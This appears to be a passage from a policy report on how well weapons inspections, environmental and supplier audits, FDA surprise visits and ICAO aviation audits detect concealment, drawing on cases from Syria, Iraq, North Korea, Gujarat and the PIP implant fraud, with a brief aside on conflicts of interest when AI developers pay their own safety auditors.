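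Because no member has ever requested an inspection, the problem is probably worse, since the first request would now look like an extraordinary step. The threat of an inspection alone may have deterred some governments from cheating, but it did not deter Syria, which kept undeclared weapons for over 12 years while any other member of the convention could have requested one.

### Libya's second stock

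Libya renounced its chemical and nuclear weapons programmes in December 2003 and joined the Chemical Weapons Convention early the next year. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas and more than 3,500 empty bombs. OPCW inspectors checked these and watched Libya crush the bombs. Unlike Syria's later declaration, Libya's led to no long public dispute about missing items.

After Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011, the new authorities reported a further stock of chemical weapons, including several hundred artillery shells for mustard gas. OPCW inspectors confirmed the stock in January 2012. Libya had hidden it for about seven years while receiving diplomatic rewards for disarming. This was closer to the worse kind of mistake, because the outside world largely believed that Libya had told the truth.

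Libya accepted IAEA nuclear safeguards in 1980 but secretly bought uranium enrichment equipment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Western intelligence agencies learned of the purchases, and in October 2003 authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. IAEA inspectors learned the extent of Libya's nuclear programme only when Libya confessed.

### Iraq's hidden programme before 1991

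Iraq is the best-known failure of nuclear safeguards. IAEA inspectors went to Tuwaitha, a research complex near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the fuel for Iraq's reactors. They correctly concluded that none of it was missing, but scientists were learning to enrich uranium elsewhere in the complex, in buildings that Iraq had not declared.

The inspectors had little chance of discovering Iraq's enrichment programme. In practice they went only to the declared material, and they did no environmental sampling. Iraq had also chosen to enrich uranium with huge electromagnets, a method most specialists considered obsolete, so foreign governments were not looking for the purchases it required.

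After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. A defector and satellite images led them to the magnets Iraq used to enrich uranium. In June 1991 inspectors photographed Iraqi lorries driving the equipment out of a military base while soldiers fired warning shots.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from the inspected fuel and make a single bomb, hoping to finish between inspections or shortly after one. The fuel was still there when inspectors visited in November. The Allied bombing in January 1991 ended the project, and outsiders learned about it only in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. If the project had continued, the IAEA might have noticed the missing fuel at its next visit, but by then Iraq could already have turned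 the uranium into metal.

The same inspections also had a success that people often forget. Iraq denied that it had ever produced biological weapons. UN inspectors added up its imports of growth medium, the nutrient mix in which laboratories grow bacteria, and found that Iraq had imported many tonnes more than hospital use could explain. They pressed Iraq on the difference, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had grown biological agents. It admitted putting them into weapons only after the defection the following month.

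### North Korea's plutonium

In 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material. It admitted separating less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took swipe samples at the plant, and the results did not fit this account.

The evidence came from radioactive decay. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 every 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again, so the amount of americium works like a clock. The share of the original plutonium-241 that has decayed after t years is

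1 − 2^(−t/14.3)

After plutonium is separated, its plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 at a known rate, so the ratio of the two shows the time since separation. About 4.7 percent has decayed after one year, 9.2 percent after two and 13.5 percent after three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium at once, every particle should have shown the same age. The samples instead pointed to several separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

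Inspectors exposed North Korea's false plutonium declaration without a defector or a change of government, using cotton swipes from a site the country had declared. But they couldn't determine from the samples how much plutonium was missing. American satellite images showed two places that seemed to hold waste from earlier plutonium separation, and the IAEA asked to visit them. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No new government has opened the archives since, so outsiders still don't know how much plutonium North Korea had separated by 1992.

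### South Africa's confession

South Africa is an example of what inspectors can do when the host helps them. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium. To check whether the declaration was complete, the IAEA had to reconstruct more than a decade of production at an enrichment plant that had already closed. In 1992 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that anything was missing.

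In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa's earlier declaration to inspectors had included the uranium from those weapons, and the inspectors had counted it without establishing that it had been used in bombs.

South Africa then let the inspectors go wherever they asked. They examined the buildings where technicians had assembled the weapons, interviewed staff, and watched workers fill in two shafts that South Africa had dug in the Kalahari Desert for nuclear tests. They also used the enrichment plant's operating records to compare the uranium that went in with the enriched and depleted uranium that came out. The agency again found no sign that anything was missing.

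Even this result had limits, because South Africa had shredded many of the weapons programme's papers before the confession, and small measurement errors add up over a decade of enrichment. The conclusion is still much stronger than any the OPCW could reach about Assad's Syria, because inspectors in South Africa could compare several kinds of records with one another and with what people told them.

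### When the inspectors were right about Iraq

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, after a four-year absence. The American and British governments were certain that Saddam Hussein had rebuilt his weapons programmes. By March 2003 the UN team for chemical and biological weapons and missiles had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which had never been inspected before. The team found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and oversaw the destruction of most of them, but found no active chemical or biological programme. The IAEA reported that it had found no plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries.

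The United States and its allies invaded anyway and sent in the Iraq Survey Group, a search team of more than a thousand people that could go anywhere and question captured officials. In 2004 it concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. Over the following years American troops came across about 5,000 old chemical munitions, mostly decayed leftovers from the 1980s, but the active programmes used to justify the war did not exist.

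Hans Blix, who led the UN team, reported a long list of items that Iraq could not account for, including some 6,500 chemical bombs. He never claimed that Iraq was free of weapons, but he warned that missing paperwork did not prove that the weapons existed. Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its stock in 1991 and kept poor records, so in 2003 it could not prove that it was telling the truth.

Inspectors spent years reporting gaps in both Syria's and Iraq's weapons declarations. Syria's gaps concealed real weapons, while most of Iraq's arose because it had destroyed weapons without documenting it. An unexplained gap is a good reason to ask for access, but it doesn't prove that a country is hiding weapons.

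### What exposes a hidden site

A common view is that inspectors check declared sites well, and that undeclared sites come to light mainly through intelligence, defectors or a new government. The record supports the second claim fairly well. A defector and satellite images led inspectors to Iraq's magnets, intelligence agencies uncovered Libya's centrifuge purchases, and new governments opened the chemical stores in Libya and Syria.

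Inspectors in North Korea and Iraq worked out for themselves that the governments were hiding something by comparing measurements at declared sites, or import records, with what the governments had told them. Such comparisons are a good way to show that a declaration is false, but a much worse way to find the missing items. Inspectors usually need outside help or a cooperative host for that.

Outside intelligence can also mislead inspectors. Blix later said his teams had gone to dozens of sites suggested by intelligence agencies and found something at only three, none of it connected with weapons of mass destruction. The agencies that had been right about Libya were badly wrong about Iraq in the same year. Inspectors are therefore useful even when intelligence is plentiful, because they can check tips on the spot.

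The evidence that inspectors check declared sites well is weaker. No one later discovered that a government in any of these countries had removed declared material without inspectors noticing. This could mean that the checks work, or that governments rarely try because it is easier to cheat in an undeclared building. Iraq's crash programme came closest to testing the checks, but the war interrupted it.

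### The cases nobody knows about

We cannot calculate a miss rate from these countries because they are not a fair sample of the countries inspectors have checked. A government that successfully hid its weapons and stayed in power does not appear in the record.

Suppose ten governments cheat and inspectors catch four of them. Two of the other six later fall, and their successors reveal the weapons. Because the remaining four still appear honest, historians know of only six cheats and calculate a detection rate of 67 percent, when the true rate is 40 percent.

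Other biases run in the opposite direction. A government that decides not to cheat because it fears inspectors leaves no trace, and a small discrepancy that inspectors correct quietly attracts less attention than a hidden arsenal. Foreign armies are also more likely to search countries that were already under suspicion, as they did in Iraq.

The record is better evidence of what a determined government can hide. Syria hid munitions from inspectors who openly distrusted it, while the Security Council received monthly reports, and the inspectors found them only after the government had fallen. A government under less suspicion could presumably hide as much for at least as long.

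## Does it matter who pays the inspector and whether the visit is announced?

Auditors and drug inspectors can usually get into the factory they want to see, unlike weapons inspectors, who often fail because a government keeps them away from the right building. But an auditor who depends on the factory for income may not report the problems they find, and a factory that knows the date of a visit can hide problems beforehand. There is good evidence, including a large randomised trial, that auditors report more honestly when the audited firm no longer chooses and pays them. The evidence on advance notice is much weaker, although European and American regulators have both moved towards surprise visits.

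### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that are likely to pollute heavily must have an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays a certified private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, for about a day each time, measures pollution in the factory's smoke and waste water, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator.

The system's formal safeguards bar an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw the firm's certificate if it files false reports. But factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, infer from these prices that auditors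 often skipped some measurements and made up the results.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, in an experiment covering all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in two industrial regions. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual system. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the rest and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then rechecked a random 20 percent of these plants' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, giving 52,500 rupees per audit to the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

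Near the end of the trial, the colleges rechecked plants in both groups, which shows how far the auditors' reports were from the truth:

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |

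Under the usual system, auditors reported nearly three quarters of plants as just below the legal limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, where a plant would look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. The auditors reported only 7 percent of plants as over the dust limit, while the rechecks found that 59 percent were over it.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers paid them, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

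Part of the gap between audits and rechecks could have arisen without false reporting. Plants in both groups knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have run their filters properly that day and switched them off before the surprise recheck. But plants under the new system had at least as much reason to do this, and the gap there was only about five percentage points, so most of the 29 percent must have been false reporting.

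### Cleaner plants, but few more compliant ones

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than in the comparison group, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. This estimate is less certain than the one for reporting, because it depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest one percent of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

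The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants had cleaned up, but mostly not enough to comply. This is probably because honest reports exposed mainly the worst polluters to serious penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant less than 50 percent over a limit, it issued a closure warning or a disconnection order less than 10 percent of the time. It did so more than 70 percent of the time when they found a plant above ten times the limit.

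Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Auditors reported much more pollution once the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The changes also depend on one another. Auditors could have gone on inventing readings if the only change had been a higher fee, and plants would still have looked for a lenient auditor if the researchers had only added rechecks.

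### What carries over to audits abroad

The trial took place within one state, so it did not test inspections across borders. It shows that auditors respond to who chooses, pays and checks them, and there is no obvious reason why this would be different abroad. A foreign buyer or regulator that controls access to its own market could assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund. AI developers who hire their own safety auditors create the same conflict of interest.

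Rechecks would be harder to copy abroad. The colleges could turn up unannounced because the state's own regulator backed them, but a host government may not back foreign inspectors in the same way. For years, China refused to let American overseers inspect the firms that audit Chinese companies.

The effect on pollution is even less likely to carry over, because it depended on penalties. In the year before the trial, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off as a penalty at least once. A foreign body can't cut off a factory's electricity, though it may be able to stop the factory's exports, which could hurt just as much.

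The study also covered only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually start colluding with the auditors. They estimate that the scheme cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but describe these figures as far from definitive.

### Audits of supplier factories

Clothing and electronics brands rely on private audits to check their suppliers' working conditions, and these audits can fail badly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of the workers.

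Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which one large auditing company had carried out between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories could not drive the results. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations, such as child labour, unpaid wages or blocked fire exits. The number varied with the circumstances of the audit:

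| Circumstance | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| The team included someone who had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The team was all women, compared with all men | 0.35 more |
| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more (could be chance) |

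Each difference is small, but if the two effects add together, an audit by a returning auditor that the supplier pays for would record about 0.9 fewer violations than one by a new auditor that the buyer pays for. Auditors with more years at the company also recorded more violations, although each extra year added less than the one before.

Unlike in the Gujarat trial, nobody rechecked the factories in this study, so the researchers know how many violations the auditors recorded but not how many there were. Buyers decided who would pay for the audits. The auditing company said these decisions did not depend on the supplier's record, but they were not random.

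In the supplier study, auditors recorded 8 percent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid. The difference was far larger in Gujarat, where auditors reported about 16 percent of readings as over the limit under the usual system and about 31 percent under the new one. One likely reason is that plants in Gujarat could shop around for a lenient auditor. Factories in the supplier study usually could not, even when they paid, because the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit. If this is right, taking away the power to choose the auditor matters more than changing who pays. The comparison is loose, though, because the Gujarat researchers also rechecked the auditors' work and paid them more.

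### The breast implant maker that passed its audits

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. For about a decade, it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. European law required an independent certifier to approve the company's quality system, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to do it.

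TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Before the auditors arrived, employees hid the containers of industrial silicone and prepared false paperwork. TÜV did not test the implants or examine the company's business records, and it left the certificate in place. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that an unusual number of implants were rupturing. A court sent the company's founder to prison in 2013.

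TÜV argued that it was also a victim of the deception. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, but had to act if it saw evidence of a problem. In 2021 a French appeal court found TÜV negligent.

Advance notice clearly helped PIP, because drums of silicone are easy to move, but it was not the only problem. An auditor who had compared PIP's purchases of approved gel with the number of implants it sold might have discovered the fraud even on an announced visit, much as nuclear inspectors compare a plant's stocks with its deliveries. PIP was also TÜV's customer, though it is unclear from this case how much that mattered. FDA inspectors, whom PIP did not pay, visited the factory in 2000 to check its saline implants and found enough wrong to send a warning letter. They did not discover the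 industrial silicone, which was in a different product.

The European Commission responded in September 2013 by recommending that certifiers make a surprise visit to each manufacturer at least once every three years, take samples, and check that purchases of key materials match the number of finished products. To get round the visa problem, it suggested that a manufacturer outside Europe give its certifier a signed invitation with the date left blank, so that the certifier can apply for a visa without revealing when it will come.

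A binding regulation replaced the old law in 2021. It requires a surprise visit only once every five years, which would still have meant about two during PIP's decade of fraud. But a two-year fraud within one of those five-year periods would have a 60 percent chance of avoiding the visit if the visit is timed at random. The regulation also stops the same lead auditor from covering one manufacturer for more than three years in a row, which makes sense given what Short and colleagues found about returning auditors. However, manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers.

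### The FDA moves to surprise visits

The FDA does not take payment from a plant for a good report, so its inspections make it easier to consider notice separately from payment. Its inspectors almost always arrive unannounced at American drug plants, but for many years they told most foreign plants weeks ahead. Several inspectors told GAO that advance notice made it harder to see how a plant operated day to day.

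The FDA had tried surprise visits abroad before. *FDA increases Number of unannounced Inspections*, a trade news item, mentions early ones at two Indian plants, Sun Pharma's at Halol and Dr Reddy's at Visakhapatnam. The journalist Katherine Eban later reported that the FDA ran a programme of short-notice and unannounced visits in India in 2014 and 2015, and that the rate of its most serious finding rose by almost 60 percent. The FDA then ended the programme. A rise of that size suggests that giving less notice helps inspectors find serious problems, but the agency did not choose the plants at random and was also paying more attention to faked data in India at the time.

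The FDA later planned new pilots in India and China, one to test surprise visits and another to test independent interpreters. The pandemic delayed both. In January 2022, when the designs were still unfinished, GAO urged the agency to decide in advance what information it would need to judge the results. Otherwise, the FDA could finish the pilots with no way to tell whether surprise had made a difference. GAO found that both pilots had made progress by May 2024.

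A year later, in May 2025, the FDA announced without waiting for a published comparison that it would make more surprise visits to foreign plants that produce food and medical products. Eglovitch and Mezher (2025), in *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order*, link the decision to an order from President Trump. The agency's main argument was fairness. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, said foreign companies had enjoyed a "double standard" because American plants got no warning.

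News India Times' *US Regulator Steps Up Surprise Inspections At Indian Drugmakers* reports that the FDA made 87 percent of its inspections in India without notice in the latest fiscal year, up from 47 percent the year before. The newspaper says the year ended on 31 March, but the figures come from an FDA official's remarks on fiscal year 2026, and the US government's fiscal year ends in September. An FDA official in Mumbai said that inspectors previously had to arrange visits through the local authorities. *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*, published by RAPS, an American society of regulatory specialists, reports that surprise visits also rose in China.

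### Do surprise visits find more?

The FDA's results in India so far do not settle this. Rediff's *Indian pharma companies see sharp drop in adverse USFDA findings in 2025* (2026) gives the outcomes of drug plant inspections there:

| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No significant problem | 158 (56%) | 109 (51%) |
| Problems the firm should fix voluntarily | 106 (37%) | 92 (43%) |
| Serious problems that may lead to official action | 20 (7%) | 11 (5%) |
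| All inspections | 284 | 212 |

The number of serious findings almost halved while surprise visits were increasing, but much of the fall happened because the FDA carried out a quarter fewer inspections. The share of visits with serious findings fell only from 7 to 5 percent, and the share with any problem rose from 44 to 49 percent. With this many inspections, chance could easily produce either change. The figures also combine announced and surprise visits, and the FDA may have inspected different plants. One analyst told Rediff that the FDA had already dealt with the weaker plants.

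A proper comparison of announced and unannounced visits would take planning. If surprise visits doubled the rate of serious findings from 7 to 14 percent, researchers would need about 300 visits of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At recent rates, drug inspections in India would take more than two years to reach that total. The year when 47 percent of visits were unannounced came close to the ideal even split, but it would allow a fair comparison only if the FDA had chosen at random which plants to warn. With 87 percent unannounced, there are few announced visits to compare.

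Comparing foreign plants with American ones can't show whether advance notice makes inspections less effective, because the plants differ in many other ways. Some people argue that foreign plants' results already show this, since the FDA says it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms had weeks to prepare. EIN Presswire's *FDA Foreign Inspection Gap Grows as U.S. Drug Imports Surge*, a press release about a journal study covering 2014 to 2024, gives a smaller gap for problems of any kind, which inspectors found in 61.9 percent of foreign inspections and 49.3 percent of American ones. The release suggests that surprise visits abroad will reveal even more, which may well be true. The study's lead author runs a company that sells regulatory intelligence.

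Studies that compare announced and unannounced visits are less encouraging about surprise inspections. In the largest set, the supplier audits by Short and colleagues, auditors recorded only 0.2 more violations on average during unannounced visits, and the true difference could be anywhere from zero to about half a violation. A randomised trial of accreditation visits to Danish hospitals, published in 2017, found no significant difference between the two.

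Notice could still do harm despite these results. Surprise should matter most when the evidence is easy to move or destroy and the people in charge mean to deceive. PIP could hide its drums in an afternoon, but a hospital can't change years of patient care in a few weeks, and a clothing factory can't easily add a staircase. A study that counts all violations equally could miss the effect of surprise on concealed frauds, because a few such cases would make little difference to the average.

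Surprise visits may also change behaviour between inspections. A firm that knows the date needs to comply only on that day, but without notice it must comply all the time or risk being caught. The FDA would need to measure this effect with something other than its inspection findings, such as tests on the drugs.

### The case for giving notice

Governments and firms have legitimate reasons to want notice of an inspection. The FDA still announces some inspections in the United States so that the right records and staff will be available. An inspector who arrives when the quality manager is on holiday or the production line is shut down may learn very little.

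A failed visit wastes much more time and money abroad. An American inspector who finds a plant in Gujarat closed has lost a flight and several days, whereas one in Ohio could drive to another plant. Applying for a visa can also alert the firm to the visit, because the inspector may need an invitation from the firm to get one.

A surprise visit has to find enough extra problems to justify its higher cost. In a hypothetical example, an agency can afford 100 announced visits or 80 surprise ones, and 40 percent of plants have a serious violation. If announced visits detect half of these violations, the agency finds 20. If surprise visits detect 60 percent, it finds about 19. The agency then gains nothing from surprise visits unless they also deter violations.

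Inspectors can get some of the benefits of both announced and unannounced visits by announcing the week but not which production line or batch they will examine. Staff who live in the host country can also reach a plant quickly, without a new visa or a long flight. The FDA has offices in India and China partly for this purpose, but in November 2021 five of the 15 drug investigator posts there were vacant.

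Small favours can undermine a surprise visit too. If the plant has booked the inspector's hotel and taxi, it will know when the inspector is coming. In its 2025 announcement, the FDA said it would clarify its policies so that investigators refuse such arrangements.

### Too few inspectors, and very different ones

Surprise inspections do little good if they are rare. The FDA made 36 percent fewer drug inspections, at home and abroad, in fiscal year 2023 than in 2019. More than 4,000 plants make drugs for the American market, so at the 2023 rate the average plant would be inspected about once every four years. *Frequency and Quality of Foreign FDA Inspections*, a trade news item, reports that the agency reviewed records and tested products at the border during the pandemic, but that these checks could not replace visits and a backlog built up.

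Records can still sometimes be a useful substitute for a visit. According to RAPS, requests for records led to more than 60 percent of the FDA's additions of drug plants or products to its import alerts over quality in fiscal year 2024. An import alert lets officials hold goods at the border, so the agency could act without sending anyone abroad. The FDA also relies on inspection reports from foreign regulators it trusts.

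The FDA is mainly short of people. The vacancy rate among its drug investigators rose from 9 percent in November 2021 to 16 percent in June 2024. GAO reports that investigators may travel up to 75 percent of the time, and that travel, pay, workload and poor training all led people to leave. More surprise visits abroad could make the travel problem worse. In March 2026 the agency was still looking for ways to reduce the burden. Eglovitch (2026) reports that it then had 200 inspectors for human and animal drugs and planned to hire 45 more, particularly for foreign sites. In August the FDA (2026) acknowledged that growing travel demands can limit how many inspections it completes.

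New recruits won't solve the problem immediately. GAO found that the FDA already had many relatively inexperienced investigators, and Short and colleagues' results suggest that inexperienced inspectors miss more violations. The supplier auditors recorded more violations as they gained experience and training, even at the same factories.

The FDA has often relied on interpreters supplied by the plant, and investigators told GAO that this raised doubts about the accuracy of what they heard. An interpreter who works for the plant has the same conflict of interest as an auditor on its payroll. Workers may also be less willing to admit that colleagues falsified a test if one of the manager's staff is translating. An independent interpreter removes this problem, but the agency has to find one who understands drug manufacturing and can travel at short notice.

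Even in well-staffed inspectorates, results may vary greatly from one inspector to another. In June 2024, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the FDA about its inspections in India and China over a decade. Their analysis found that sixteen inspectors identified at least one problem on every visit they made in India, more than 325 in all, while other inspectors rarely identified any.

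Luck is unlikely to explain this. EIN Presswire reports that 62.3 percent of FDA inspections in India found problems over roughly the same years. If every inspector found problems at that rate, one who made 20 visits would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding them every time. Managers may have sent the toughest inspectors to the worst plants, which would make the differences between inspectors look larger than they are. Otherwise, a plant's result depends heavily on which inspector visits. The FDA could test this by sending a second inspector, unannounced, to a random sample of plants soon after the first visit, as the researchers in Gujarat did with their auditors.

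## How much depends on the host government?

A foreign inspector who finds a fault usually has to leave the repair to the host government, which may lack the means or the will to make it. Scholars disagree about which more often explains why states break international rules. The answer affects whether outsiders should offer help or threaten penalties.

### Help or penalties?

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. They assume that states tend to keep their agreements, though they admit that nobody can prove this or its opposite. A government negotiates a treaty to suit its interests before it signs. Afterwards its officials mostly follow the rules out of routine, because reopening every decision would take too much time. Chayes and Chayes trace many failures to comply to unclear rules, weak capacity, or the time that large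 changes take.

Unclear rules cause trouble even between states with plenty of experts. The 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences required early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country. The Soviet Union put some radars as far as 400 km inside its border, which the wording arguably allowed, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, 700 km from the nearest border, and eventually admitted that this was a breach. The United States tested parts of a space-based missile defence under its own secret rules about what counted as a forbidden component. Those rules often depended on design details that outsiders could not necessarily see, so a Soviet observer might have had no way to check whether a test complied.

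A government's capacity matters more for some commitments than others. Any government can comply with a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests by doing nothing. To cut sulphur pollution, it has to pass a law, write detailed regulations, and make power stations and drivers obey them. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of the main chemicals it covers. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. Rich countries have gaps in capacity too. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, countries whose export controls were presumably among the strictest in the world.

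Chayes and Chayes prefer clearer rules, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use. They also think a treaty can survive some violations, much as most American communities accept drivers going about ten miles an hour over the limit on main highways.

A government's political capacity does not always affect whether it complies with a treaty. The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 set limits on air pollution, mainly for European countries. Its wording was clear and its members had enough time to comply, but those with more political capacity were no better at meeting their limits. However, most of these countries were fairly rich, so few may have been weak enough for capacity to make a difference.

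Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that states mostly comply with treaties, but they think this is because most treaties ask for little. They imagine a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals and finds that it makes no more mistakes in concert than one in a district that kept all its rehearsals. This doesn't show that rehearsals are useless, because the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose what they sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect everyone to break.

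This argument depends on a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and his colleagues model two countries that charge each other tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. The larger the cut, the more either country gains by cheating while the other complies. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but it is hard to avoid the conclusion that a treaty that demands more needs a stronger penalty.

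The same reasoning applies to inspections. Suppose a factory saves $1 million by ignoring a modest rule and $10 million by ignoring a demanding one, and inspectors catch half of all violations. The penalty must exceed $2 million to deter the first violation and $20 million to deter the second. If the largest penalty available is $12 million, inspectors would have to catch more than 83 percent of violations to deter the factory from breaking the demanding rule.

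Counting violations can't settle this disagreement, which depends mainly on what governments would have done without the treaty. Each side seems to be right about some cases. Libya and Assad's Syria hid chemical weapons that a treaty required them to give up, and neither vague wording nor a shortage of staff explains that. The missing ozone reports look much more like a problem that money and training could solve.

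### When the inspection is the threat

A government that is complying might still refuse inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival may also show that rival where to attack. Inspectors who confirm that a base contains no forbidden missiles also learn its layout, and some of them may be spies.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the most intrusive inspections of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War because he believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. The inspections therefore never reassured the world that his weapons programmes had ended, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that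 Germany was staying weak. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which governments could count through ordinary spying.

Their model can be simplified with invented numbers. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs a government 1 unit a year and has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in any year. Success would leave the government 60 units better off than if its rival caught it, so a year of cheating brings an expected gain of 0.1 × 60 − 1, or 5 units. An arms control deal rewards the government with 10 units, which it loses if the rival detects the programme or if the programme succeeds and the weapon becomes obvious. If p is the chance that the rival detects an unfinished programme, the expected loss from cheating is

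(0.1 + 0.9 × p) × reward

Satellites alone might give a 20 percent chance of detecting cheating, which makes the government's expected loss 2.8 units. That is less than the gain of 5 units, so the government cheats. Inspectors might raise the chance of detection to 60 percent and the expected loss to 6.4 units, which is enough to deter it.

Now suppose that what the inspectors learn would make the rival 4 units better off in a war. The rival will then keep to the deal only if the deal also gives it 4 more units, which leaves the inspected government a reward of 6. The expected loss from cheating falls to 3.8 units, and the deal fails even with inspectors, although neither government is irrational or especially dishonest.

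Refusing an inspection is weaker evidence of guilt when the inspecting side is also a military threat, because the government may fear what else inspectors would learn. A government that is hiding weapons can give the same excuse. One way to tell the difference is to offer an inspection that reveals less. Chemical weapons inspectors do something similar for companies when they set their instruments to report only weapons-related chemicals. A government that fears only revealing other secrets should be willing to discuss such limits, while one that is hiding weapons will probably raise a new objection.

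### Scoring governments on aviation safety

Civil aviation has unusually detailed figures on what host governments can do. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) started auditing national aviation authorities in 1999 and had audited 187 of its 193 member states by the end of 2024.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains how it scores them. Auditors work through a standard list of questions, which had 790 entries during the period from 2022 to 2024. Each question covers one area of aviation, such as accident investigation, and one element of supervision, such as having an aviation law or training inspectors. The auditors mark each answer as satisfactory or not, and the score is

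satisfactory answers / applicable questions × 100

A country that builds no aircraft can skip the questions on aircraft design. If 700 questions apply to a country and it satisfies 483, it scores 69 percent. ICAO reported in July 2026 that the world average for 2025 was also 69 percent.

The formula weights every question equally, so a missing procedure can lower a country's score as much as a failure to inspect its airlines. ICAO also calculates a separate score for the questions with the greatest effect on safety.

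Averages hide a large difference between writing rules and enforcing them. These are ICAO's scores for 2024:

| What auditors examined | World | Europe and North Atlantic | West and Central Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 78% | 85% | 83% |
| Qualified technical staff | 63% | 67% | 61% |
| Continuing surveillance of the industry | 63% | 77% | 48% |
| Resolving safety problems | 57% | 70% | 36% |

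West and Central African states have nearly caught up with Europe on aviation law, but their score for resolving safety problems is only about half as high. Between 2014 and 2024, their score for technical staff rose from 35 to 61 percent, while their score for resolving problems rose only from 29 to 36 percent. Passing aviation laws is easier than enforcing them against airlines. The scores do not show whether a government failed to ground an airline because it had no inspectors or because the owner had political connections.

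The world average has improved slowly. It was 62.5 percent in 2014, ICAO put it at 68.2 percent at the end of 2021, and it has risen by less than one point since then. Individual countries' scores change much more. ICAO compared successive audits of the same states and found 50 cases in which the score rose, by an average of 21 points, and 39 in which it fell, by an average of 15. Capacity can evidently decline as well as grow, although changes in the audit questions may explain some of the movement.

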